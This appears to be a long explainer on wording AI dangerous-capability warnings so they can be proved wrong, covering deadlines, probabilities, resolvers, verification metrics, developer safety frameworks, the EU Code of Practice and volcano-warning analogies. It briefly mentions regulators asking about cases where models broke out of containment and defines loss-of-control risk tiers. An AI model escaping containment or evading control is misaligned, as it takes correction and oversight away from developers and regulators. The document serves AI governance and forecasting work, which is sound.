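# Dangerous-capability warnings with deadlines: how to say an AI capability is near in a way that can be proved wrong

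## What makes a warning about an AI capability open to being proved wrong?

A dangerous-capability warning is a public or regulatory statement that an AI model will soon be able to do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer systems. AI companies, governments and independent testers issue such warnings. A typical one might be "Models may soon help novices make biological weapons."

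Nothing that could happen would show this sentence to be false. If ten years pass and no novice has made a weapon, the speaker can reply that the danger is still on its way, because "soon" sets no deadline, and "may" allows for its never arriving at all. If a careful experiment finds that novices with a chatbot do no better than novices with a search engine, the speaker can reply that it tested only one model, while the sentence is about models in general, including those nobody has built yet. "Help" is also vague enough to include tidying up a novice's shopping list. A sceptic can use the same vagueness to deny that any result, however alarming, counts as help, so the warning cannot be clearly right either.

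A warning that an AI capability will arrive "soon" can't be proved wrong, however precise the rest of the wording is, because "soon" sets no end date. The capability could still arrive on any later day, so someone would have to watch every future day to refute the claim. With an end date, they would only have to watch a finite number of days.

### Evaluations, thresholds and safety frameworks

Rewriting the warning so that it can be proved wrong requires some terms from AI testing. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, or a harmless stand-in for it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the main methods. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that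 the developer already considers safe. If the new model does consistently worse, the testers can usually stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill whose absence, experts believe, keeps amateurs from causing serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures by hand. In a threat simulation, people work through a long part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success. An experiment that makes this comparison is called an uplift trial. All these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, because a capable model can look harmless when elicitation is poor.

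A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed, and a safety framework is the published policy that links thresholds to tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. By December 2025 twelve companies had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. A model is High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI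 defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

A warning that names one of these thresholds is still imprecise, because a threshold describes an ability but doesn't specify what observation would show that a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

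### Adding the missing parts

The vague sentence first needs to specify a capability, including who does what, with how much help, and compared with what. It could become "An AI model will at least double the rate at which people with no laboratory training complete a set of virology procedures, compared with people who have only a search engine." With this wording, the warner can't later claim to have been right because a model writes convincing scam emails or speeds up a professor's work.

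Even careful authors find it hard to define a threshold that has only one meaning. A threshold in Anthropic's policy of February 2026 concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the ambiguity in the policy's change log, and in April it chose the first meaning. The two meanings can give different results, because twice the research effort need not yield twice the progress. If someone had forecast in March that a model would cross this threshold by the end of the year, the forecast could have been right under one meaning and wrong under the other.

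A warning also needs a specific test. Suppose the warner specifies an uplift trial with 200 untrained volunteers, half of them with access to the model, and says that the event has happened if the half with the model succeeds at least twice as often as the other half. Choosing the test in advance stops the warner from later counting other evidence, such as a high score on a biology exam or an expert's worry after an afternoon with the chatbot. The description should also cover elicitation, meaning how testers will draw out the model's abilities, or a disappointing result will start an argument about whether they tried hard enough. That argument could be reasonable, since Anthropic reported in an October 2024 entry that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

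The warning needs a window, such as 1 January to 31 December 2027. The end date stops the warner from saying "not yet" after the window closes, and the start date stops them from claiming credit for a result that already existed. The warner must also say what happens if nobody runs the trial that year, since otherwise a lack of testing would protect the warning just as vague wording would. Only then can events prove the warning wrong, which they do unless a trial in 2027 finds the doubling.

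A careful forecaster, though, is seldom certain and will want to put "may" back in, which would make the warning impossible to prove wrong even with a time window. The forecaster can avoid this by giving a probability, such as 70%, because "may" covers a 1% chance as well as a 90% chance. A single unmet 70% warning still refutes little, since such warnings are expected to fail three times in ten, so the forecaster has to be judged mostly on their record over many warnings.

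A numerical probability also lets other people decide whether to act. In the US National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics*, acting costs C whether or not the event occurs, and not acting costs L if it does. The average loss from not acting is the probability *p* times L, so if acting would avert the whole loss, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than C/L. A laboratory supplier that could spend $1 million on a year of stricter order screening to avert a $20 million loss should do so at any probability above 5%. The supplier cannot make this calculation from a warning that uses only "may". A probability without a time window is not enough either, because the $1 million buys one year of screening and *p* has to refer to the same year.

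The last part is a resolver, the person or body that applies the rules when the window closes. The trial might find success 1.9 times as high, or a third of the volunteers might drop out, and a warner who judges the case alone will be inclined to see a doubling. The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic revised one threshold in April 2026 and another in May, so a warning that names a threshold should quote the version in force on the day of the warning. A warner can avoid most of these problems by publishing the rules in advance and naming a resolver outside their own organisation to apply them.

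With these changes, the sentence reads: "There is a 70% chance that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, a trial of the stated design will find that an AI model at least doubles untrained people's success, as judged by the named resolver." It is clumsier than the original and claims much less, but nobody could have checked most of what was removed.

### Forecasts, findings and precautions

AI companies make three kinds of statement that sound alike in a headline, but only a forecast needs a deadline. A forecast is a claim that a model will cross a capability threshold. A finding is a claim that an existing model has crossed one. In a precautionary activation, a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model has crossed it.

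On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. As a precaution, OpenAI tightened its security and paused the internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold, on evidence that included working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

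The September finding could be proved wrong without a time window, because a second team with access to Astra could repeat the tests straight away. The August statement is much harder to prove wrong, because "we cannot rule it out" describes OpenAI's evidence at the time and would have remained true even if Astra had later been found to be well below the threshold. Anthropic took the same kind of step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before determining whether the model required them. It said it might remove the protections if the model proved not to have crossed the threshold. Removing them would not have made the decision a false alarm, because Anthropic had not predicted that the model would cross it.

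Precautionary activations may well become more common. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. The harder a threshold is to rule out, the less an activation shows about how close the model is to it.

Mixing up the categories also makes real forecasts harder to grade properly. In June 2025 OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) forecast that upcoming models would reach High in biology, but gave no date or probability. A month later the company released ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as the first model it "treated as" High. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether treating a model as High is the same as its being High. A forecaster needs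 to settle that beforehand, and the safer choice is to say that treating a model as High does not count, because otherwise a developer could fulfil its own warning by being cautious.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once warnings have windows, anyone can sort the outcomes into four kinds. A hit is a warning followed by the event within the window, and a false alarm is a warning whose window closes without the event. A miss is an event with no warning before it. A correct silence, which meteorologists call a correct negative, is a window with neither a warning nor an event. In an invented example, an institute considers 40 pairings of a capability with a twelve-month window, and for each one it either warns on the window's first day or stays silent.

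| | Event happened | Event did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute warned | 4 hits | 6 false alarms | 10 |
| Institute stayed silent | 2 misses | 28 correct silences | 30 |
| Total | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that the event did not follow, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false alarm *rate* is the share of non-events that drew a warning, here 6 out of 34, or about 18%. The National Weather Service cautions against confusing the two, but specialists do confuse them. *False alarms and close calls*, a study of American tornado warnings, gave a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for 2003, but that figure was the false alarm ratio. A *Corrigendum* (2009) to the study revisited the terms.

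For AI warnings, the ratio is more useful than the rate, because the rate is easy to dilute. If the institute added 100 far-fetched pairings and correctly gave no warning on any of them, its false alarm rate would drop from 18% to under 5% (6 out of 134), but six in ten of its warnings would still fail. Overall accuracy is misleading for a similar reason. The institute was right on 32 of the 40 pairings, or 80%, but it would have scored 85% if it had never issued a warning. *Forecast verification*, a guide by weather researchers, notes that the most common outcome dominates this measure, which for rare events means "no event".

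A ratio of 60% is not necessarily bad. According to the same guide, forecasters may deliberately over-predict a rare event, such as fog at airports, when a miss would have serious consequences. An institute should report the ratio alongside its hit rate, here 4 of the 6 events, because it can reduce false alarms by warning only when it is almost sure, but will then miss more events. It should also report the lead time, which is the time between a warning and the event. If the four hits came 2, 5, 8 and 9 months after their warnings, the average lead time was 6 months. That average excludes the two missed events, for which defenders had no lead time.

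A warning can be proved wrong only if it sets a window. Hannah Barnes, in a paper on American tornado warnings, defines a false alarm as a warning with no confirmed touchdown within its stated place and time. By that definition, 75% of the warnings in 2008 were false alarms. Without those limits, the figure would have been zero, and meaningless. Strict limits can be harsh, and *False alarms and close calls* criticizes the usual measures for giving forecasters no credit for near misses. If an AI capability arrived three weeks after the window closed, the warning would likewise count as a false alarm. A resolver can record how late the capability was, but moving the window afterwards would make the warning as vague as "soon".

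### What a deadline is good for

Safeguards take time to build and money to run. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude Opus 4, it judged that near-future models might need stricter protections, and Anthropic says that early start let it develop and test them before it needed them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Hospital networks and software maintainers outside these companies face the same kind of expense with less information. A warning with a window and a probability lets them decide what to finish by January and what can wait, while a warning that says only "soon" leaves them to either start paying now with no end date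 or do nothing.

A deadline also lets readers find out whose warnings deserve attention. *Forecast verification* compares a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until the result is known. An undated warning never reaches a result, so even twenty of them don't give a forecaster a track record.

Finally, a warning needs an end date. Without one, old warnings accumulate, and the people who gave them seldom have an occasion to take them back. When the window in the example closes on 31 December 2027, the warner has to either stop warning or issue a new warning, with a new date and a probability that takes account of the year's results. The laboratory supplier then knows whether to pay for another year of screening.

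## What do developers say now when a capability is near, and what do the rules ask of them?

During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each warned the public that their coming models might cross a capability threshold. They usually named the threshold, so readers could look up roughly which ability the company meant. None gave a calendar date or a numerical probability.

### The wording of recent warnings

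In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That ability is OpenAI's High threshold in biology, and it expected its models to cross it "in the near future". The warning appeared in the system card (the document describing a new model's tests and safeguards) for deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI made the same forecast about "upcoming" models in a June 2025 post on biology.

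Anthropic gave a similar warning in February 2025. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model might need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic designed these stricter protections against theft and misuse for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It runs early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, a score set low enough that a model passing it might reach the full level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for the first cyber level. Google DeepMind wrote that later versions could reach that level in "the next few months", and that it had sped up its work on safeguards.

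OpenAI's December 2025 statement on cybersecurity is harder to classify. The company was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, which describes its preparations more than its expectations. But it also published scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected upcoming models to continue the trend.

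| Warning | Capability | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | High in biology | "in the near future" | "expect" |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Need for ASL-3 safeguards | "next model" | "substantial probability" |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | First cyber level | "the next few months" | "possible" |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | High in biology | "upcoming" models | "expect" |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | High in cybersecurity | "each new model" | "could" |

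No company said which test result would settle its warning, or appointed anyone outside the company to judge it.

Anthropic's window has the clearest end, the release of its next model, but Anthropic decides when to release it and whether a minor update counts as a new model. Google DeepMind's "next few months" is closer to a date, but a hospital's security team could take it to mean anything from two months to nine. The other phrases never expire, because there will always be upcoming models.

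The words for likelihood are even weaker, since a reader could take "substantial" to mean 20% or 70%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also hedged twice in the same claim. Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model *may* need safeguards, and Google DeepMind found it possible that later versions *could* reach the level. Taken literally, these claims are about what might be possible, so no later test result would contradict them.

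Google DeepMind already had most of what a testable warning needs: a threshold, a testing programme and a rough idea of the timing. It would still have had to commit to a probability and a date, publish the tests that would settle the forecast, and find an outside judge. For example, it could have written that there was a 40% chance of a Gemini model reaching the first cyber level, on a stated set of tests, by 30 September 2025, though this percentage and date are invented.

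OpenAI's exercise scores could have supported a dated forecast too, but only a short-range one. They rose 49 points in three months, or about 16 points a month. At that pace they would have reached 100% in another month and a half, after which the exercises could no longer measure improvement. OpenAI would also have had to say what score, if any, corresponds to High, because solving practice exercises is easier than attacking a defended company.

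### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a threshold

Many of the best-known statements about dangerous capabilities are precautionary activations, which make no forecast. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it could not clearly rule out the relevant risks, though it had done so for every earlier model. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and in its August statement on Astra it applied the same reasoning at the Critical level.

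The wording reflects how the tests work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that a low score on some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI then looks at slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour and expensive tests by outside organisations, before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". A company that must decide about a launch before this slower evidence is complete can honestly say only that it cannot rule the threshold out.

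This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, because a mistake will usually mean too much protection. But it gives outsiders very little information about timing. Suppose a developer can rule out that a model has reached a threshold if it scores below 80 on a test. One model scores 60 and its successor scores 85. The developer can no longer rule out the threshold, but it can't tell from the score whether the capability will arrive with the next model or five models later, because the test wasn't designed to measure how much more the models must improve. A forecast also needs an estimate of how fast successive models improve, which tests of a single model don't provide.

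Precautionary announcements also tend to come late. OpenAI announced its treatment of ChatGPT agent when it launched the product, so outsiders who learned of the risk from that announcement had no lead time. The June post had given them about a month's notice, but OpenAI didn't tell them how long they had.

### The EU's requirement for dated estimates

European rules ask developers for a timeline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, and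 developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires each signatory to write a safety framework with systemic risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. Signatories must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. They must set tiers for four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people.

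Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code requires signatories to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. If a signatory's best model is in Tier 1 for cyber offence, it must estimate when it will have a model beyond Tier 1. Once it has a Tier 2 model, it must estimate when it will go beyond Tier 2, so each of these risks always has an open forecast. Signatories must justify each estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

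This is much closer to a testable warning than anything in the table above. It includes a capability, which the signatory has to make measurable, and a time. But the probability is optional, because estimates under the Code *may* take the form of time ranges or probability distributions. A distribution gives the probability that the event will happen by each date. A range alone, such as "6 to 24 months", doesn't show whether the developer is 50% or 95% sure of it. If the model arrives in month 30, the developer can reply that the range covered only the most likely period.

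The event itself is also hard for outsiders to observe. The estimate is of when a developer will *have* a model, which may be months before anyone else can use it. That is the right moment to forecast for some dangers, since a thief can steal a model before its release and the developer's own staff may already be using it. But the Code requires a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market and after certain major changes, with lighter evaluations in between. For a while, the developer may be the only one who can tell whether its forecast has come true.

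Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. Under Measure 10.2, they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it. For reports on individual models, Samwald and colleagues specify that the summary must cover the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. They set no such minimum for frameworks, so a company can leave the timeline out of its published summary.

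Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this private. Competitors could use a date for the next tier to infer when a company expects to finish its next large model. The Code also describes information on future developments as "subject to change", which may make companies more candid with a regulator than with the public. But if the estimate is secret, hospitals and software maintainers, who would have to prepare for a dangerous model, cannot plan around it or check the company's record.

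Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and give each revision a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. The AI Office could therefore compare an estimate from the 2026 version with what the company reported in 2027, but the Code does not require anyone to do this. Its yearly framework assessment covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it, so a company could pass despite a long run of bad forecasts. The closest requirement is that safety margins allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other uncertainties. A developer that had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it forecast could reasonably read this as a reason to widen its margins.

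The Code also requires a signatory reporting on a new model to describe how it intends to develop that model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in their capabilities. This description has a clear time window, but it doesn't have to include probabilities and can stay at a high level. The signatory must also make its best efforts to gather information for its timeline estimates while people are using the model. Elsewhere the Code is vaguer about timing than Measure 1.1(2)(c). Signatories must act if a risk is reasonably foreseeable to become unacceptable "soon", but the Code doesn't say how soon that is.

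### How METR would fill the gap

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a timeline under the Code could look like. METR wrote it in August 2025 from the point of view of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain so that companies could copy it. METR doesn't present it as ideal, or as necessarily meeting every requirement of the Code.

The timelines section uses cyber offence as its example, and developers are told to repeat the exercise for every risk. It has one sentence with blanks for a probability and a number of months, followed by blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 10th percentile, for example, is the time by which the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the event will have happened. The entries below are invented.

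| Blank in the template | Entry | Date, counting from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within a number of months | 60% within 12 months | 1 January 2028 |
| 10th percentile | 3 months | 1 April 2027 |
| 50th percentile | 10 months | 1 November 2027 |
| 90th percentile | 30 months | 1 July 2029 |

The developer thinks there is a 10% chance of exceeding its current tier by April 2027, an even chance by November 2027, and a 90% chance by July 2029. The first line partly repeats the percentiles, so readers can use it to check that the numbers are consistent. If the developer had written 60% within 12 months but put the 50th percentile at 18 months, the two would contradict each other.

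The percentiles help people with different amounts to lose set different deadlines, whereas a single "most likely date" would push them towards the same one. A hospital network that would find new defences worth their cost at any probability above 10% should aim to finish them by about April, even though the developer thinks the event is as likely to come after 1 November as before it. A company with less at stake might wait.

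The template has blanks below the numbers for a justification, the underlying assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. These matter when a forecast fails. If the developer assumed that it would double its computing power in 2027 and then couldn't buy the chips, it may have misjudged the chip market and been right about AI. But that explanation is credible only if the developer wrote down the assumption beforehand.

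The tier definitions determine how easy such a forecast is to grade. METR's cyber tier is fairly precise. A model reaches it when, after good elicitation, it can solve half of the offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers can count solved challenges, but they still have to agree on which challenges to use and how long each would take an expert.

The biological tier is less satisfactory. METR describes it as a model that significantly raises non-experts' chances of making or using a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautionary measures, and presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory uplift trial, shows otherwise. This presumption allows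 a forecast to be resolved even if nobody pays for a trial, but it makes three companies' caution the standard for everyone else's forecasts. A developer could correctly predict that its model would reach the tier even if the model gave novices no real help.

METR (2025) revised the example in November. It added a second cyber tier, for challenges that would take an expert 40 hours, and raised one test for the AI research tier from eight-hour projects to 40-hour ones. An August forecast about the research tier would therefore concern a much easier task than a November forecast.

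In the November version, a developer must also disclose projected capabilities to government cybersecurity agencies before it starts developing a model for the higher cyber tier. This would warn defenders before the model existed, which neither a system card nor a precautionary activation can do.

METR's template still needs a blank for a resolver and a rule for what happens if the developer stops running the relevant tests to make a warning complete. It also has no blank for a start date, though the framework's date can serve as one. These are small additions compared with the difficult part, choosing the numbers, which a developer would already have done by filling in the existing blanks.

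### What the published frameworks contain

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is both the public summary of its EU safety framework and the framework that California law requires. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In cyber offence, a Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks that keep small organisations from scaling up their attacks. Tier 3 has nearly the same wording as OpenAI's Critical level.

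The document gives no date by which OpenAI expects to reach any tier, and no probability of reaching one. OpenAI may still have made estimates. The full framework goes to the AI Office, and the Code allows the company to leave the timeline out of the summary. Outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator received a careful probability distribution, a loose range or no estimate.

The public tiers also leave it unclear what the current estimate for cyber offence would refer to. OpenAI found in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level. If that puts Astra in Tier 3, the Code requires OpenAI to define a higher tier that Astra has not reached, and to state in its timeline when it expects to exceed Tier 3. The published document stops at Tier 3. OpenAI may have defined a fourth tier in the confidential version, but the public has neither a description of the next dangerous cyber capability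 nor a date for it.

OpenAI publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. That may be right, but nobody can estimate when a tier will be reached if none is defined. Apart from those for AI that improves itself, OpenAI's published tiers for loss of control are also exploratory. OpenAI says these may change substantially, so a forecast about one of them could lose its meaning before its deadline.

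Anthropic comes closer to public grading. Under version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, it sets dated goals for its safety work and reports publicly on how well it has met them, but the policy doesn't call for a dated forecast of when a model will cross a capability threshold. The company is evidently willing to let people see it miss a deadline, but forecasting a capability is harder than planning a project, because Anthropic cannot know in advance what a new model will be able to do. It does, however, know more than any outsider about when it will train that model and how much computing power it will use.

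Google DeepMind's alert thresholds imply a forecast, because they flag a level that a model may reach before the next evaluations. To make each alert a dated warning, the company would have to publish the date of those evaluations and how often it expects a model to reach the flagged level by then. If it expected this after three in ten alerts, readers could treat each alert as a 30% warning and check that figure after about a dozen alerts. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) doesn't require it to publish either the date or the expected frequency. As a signatory of the Code, Google must give the AI Office the same kind of estimates as OpenAI and Anthropic.

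California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and respond to serious incidents. Developers do not have to include an estimate of when a model will cross a threshold. The EU requires such estimates but does not require developers to publish them, so a developer can comply with both sets of rules without giving the public a forecast.

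The California law at least leaves room for such a forecast. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers might worry about publishing a forecast that later fails. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption should cover an honest 60% forecast published with its reasoning, even if the event doesn't happen.

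### Pooled forecasts

Developers could combine their forecasts so that they can share them without exposing their individual plans. The Code already allows signatories to use aggregate forecasts and surveys that they produce with other developers. They could organise this through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The Taskforce discussed pooled, anonymised forecasts at its meeting on 27 March 2026.

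Pooling would remove the main commercial objection to publishing a date. If five companies submitted estimates and the AI Office released only the combined result, a competitor would learn little about any one company's next model. The public would get a forecast from the people who know the most about upcoming models. The combined forecasts could also build a track record over the years, although it wouldn't show which companies' estimates had been accurate.

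Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), each company forecasts only its own models, but a hospital needs to know when *any* company will have a dangerous one. Suppose each of five developers sees a 20% chance of reaching a certain cyber tier within a year. The average is 20%. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them reaches it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough and will succeed or fail together, that probability is 20%. The actual figure is probably between the two, since the companies use similar methods but don't advance at the same pace. It can't be worked out from the average of individual forecasts, so the pool should also collect each participant's estimate of the chance that at least one developer will reach the tier.

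For this to work, the participants also need a common tier. OpenAI's Tier 2 in cyber offence, METR's eight-hour test and Google DeepMind's first cyber level describe different abilities, so an average of their dates would not apply to any of them. The Code lets each signatory define its own tiers, but the AI Office could choose one measurable event for the pool without asking anyone to rewrite a framework.

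There is little public sign that the idea of pooling forecasts has moved forward. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the meeting of 17 July 2026, where participants discussed how to monitor models after release, how to satisfy copyright rules, and when a developer may advance its models' capabilities in response to a competitor's potentially unsafe system. Pooled forecasts do not appear in the summary, though the AI Office may have continued the work in private.

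Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. This power gives the office a stronger means of obtaining forecasts, but its known questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on loss of control are about past events. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes requests about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the companies changed as a result.

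The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, helped write those questions. At its meeting on 23 November, it began planning work on evaluations and on each of the four main risks. The Commission's account doesn't mention capability forecasts, but the AI Office invited the panel to propose further topics.

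## How do volcano and earthquake warnings use time windows?

Volcanologists and seismologists have put time windows on public warnings for decades, and many of those windows have ended. The results of being precise have been mixed. At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, scientists attached windows of two weeks and 24 hours to their alert levels. The warnings saved thousands of lives, but the scientists later wished they had been less specific about time. At Parkfield in California, seismologists gave a 95% probability that an earthquake would happen by a set date. The date passed without one, and other researchers learned a good deal from the failure.

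### From unrest to an alert level

A volcano observatory looks for unrest, a marked departure from a volcano's usual behaviour. Seismometers detect small earthquakes, tiltmeters and satellite receivers show whether the ground is swelling, and other instruments measure sulphur dioxide, a gas that rising magma gives off. Scientists can't predict an eruption date from any of these measurements, because magma often rises part of the way and stops. They combine the evidence into an alert level, a number or colour that a mayor can act on without knowing geology.

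Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) compared volcanic alert schemes from 11 countries in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*. Besides giving each level a number or colour, a scheme may list the signs that define the level, briefly describe the volcano's state, recommend actions and indicate the time before an eruption. Only the colour codes for aviation follow an international standard, according to *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, a page from the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories. Volcanoes, monitoring equipment and the needs of local people differ too much for a single scheme.

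Officials need to know when a volcano might erupt, because moving a hospital takes days, but scientists often know least about the timing. If a volcano has been quiet for centuries, no instruments recorded how its last eruption began, and a volcano that erupts often may give almost no warning of a small explosion. Some observatories therefore leave timing out of their warnings. In the current American scheme, the second-highest alert level can mean that an eruption has become more likely but its timing is uncertain.

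### Pinatubo, 1991

Pinatubo had not erupted for about 500 years when explosions opened new steam vents on 2 April 1991. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) and the US Geological Survey (USGS) set up a joint observatory. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, is the team's own account of its work. The team couldn't tell from earthquakes alone whether magma was rising, because hot groundwater or fault movement can also cause them. On 13 May, the team took measurements from a helicopter and found that the volcano was emitting about 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day. This ruled out fault movement and made magma the most likely cause.

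The team introduced a five-level scheme the same day. The team knew nothing about the signs that preceded Pinatubo's earlier eruptions, so it chose not to promise a prediction. The levels described the unrest, and the times attached to Levels 3 and 4 were meant to show how soon an eruption *might* follow.

| Date in 1991 | Level | Meaning in the scheme | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 2 | Magma probably rising; could eventually lead to an eruption | Earthquake activity stayed broadly constant until the end of May |
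| 5 June | 3 | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if unrest keeps increasing | Large explosions began 7 days later |
| 7 June | 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | Observers confirmed a lava dome the next morning; large explosions began 5 days later |
| 9 June | 5 | Eruption in progress | Large explosions began on 12 June and reached their climax on 15 June |
| 4 September | 3 | As above | The year's last small explosion came the same day |
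| 4 December | 2 | As above | Earthquake swarms resumed in July 1992 |

The two-week warning came true, but whether the 24-hour warning, Level 4, did depends on what counts as an eruption. The growth of a lava dome, a mound of thick lava squeezed out of the vent, is technically an eruption, and by that standard the warning came true within a day. But people were preparing for a large explosion, which came after five days. The team had meant Level 5 to cover only large explosive eruptions, but left out the words "large explosive" to keep the scheme simple, and later regretted it.

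The word "possible" caused more confusion. The media and the public first took Level 3 to mean an eruption in exactly two weeks and then, after the team explained, an eruption at some point within two weeks. One military commander thought Level 4 gave him 24 hours to evacuate Clark Air Base. When 24 hours passed at Level 4 without an explosion, reporters complained that the prediction had failed, although the scientists had never meant to make one. No outcome could have proved "possible within 24 hours" wrong.

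The Level 5 declaration was based on a mistaken report of a pyroclastic flow, a fast and deadly avalanche of hot ash and gas. A later flight showed that the observers, who were west of the volcano, had seen something less dangerous. Punongbayan and colleagues think the error helped, because the higher level persuaded more people to leave. On 10 June about 14,500 Americans left Clark. More than 60,000 people had fled by the climax of the eruption, and the team estimates that over 20,000 of them would otherwise have died. Between 200 and 300 people died, most of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash.

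The scheme also had stand-down rules, which made the team wait after unrest decreased before lowering the level. The wait was a week to go from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours from Level 3 to Level 2. Earthquakes sometimes die away shortly before an eruption, because the magma has already broken through most of the rock above it or has temporarily become too stiff to rise. Without a waiting period, officials might send people home during the most dangerous hours. A sudden fall in sulphur dioxide was even one of the signs that led the team to declare Level 3 on 5 June.

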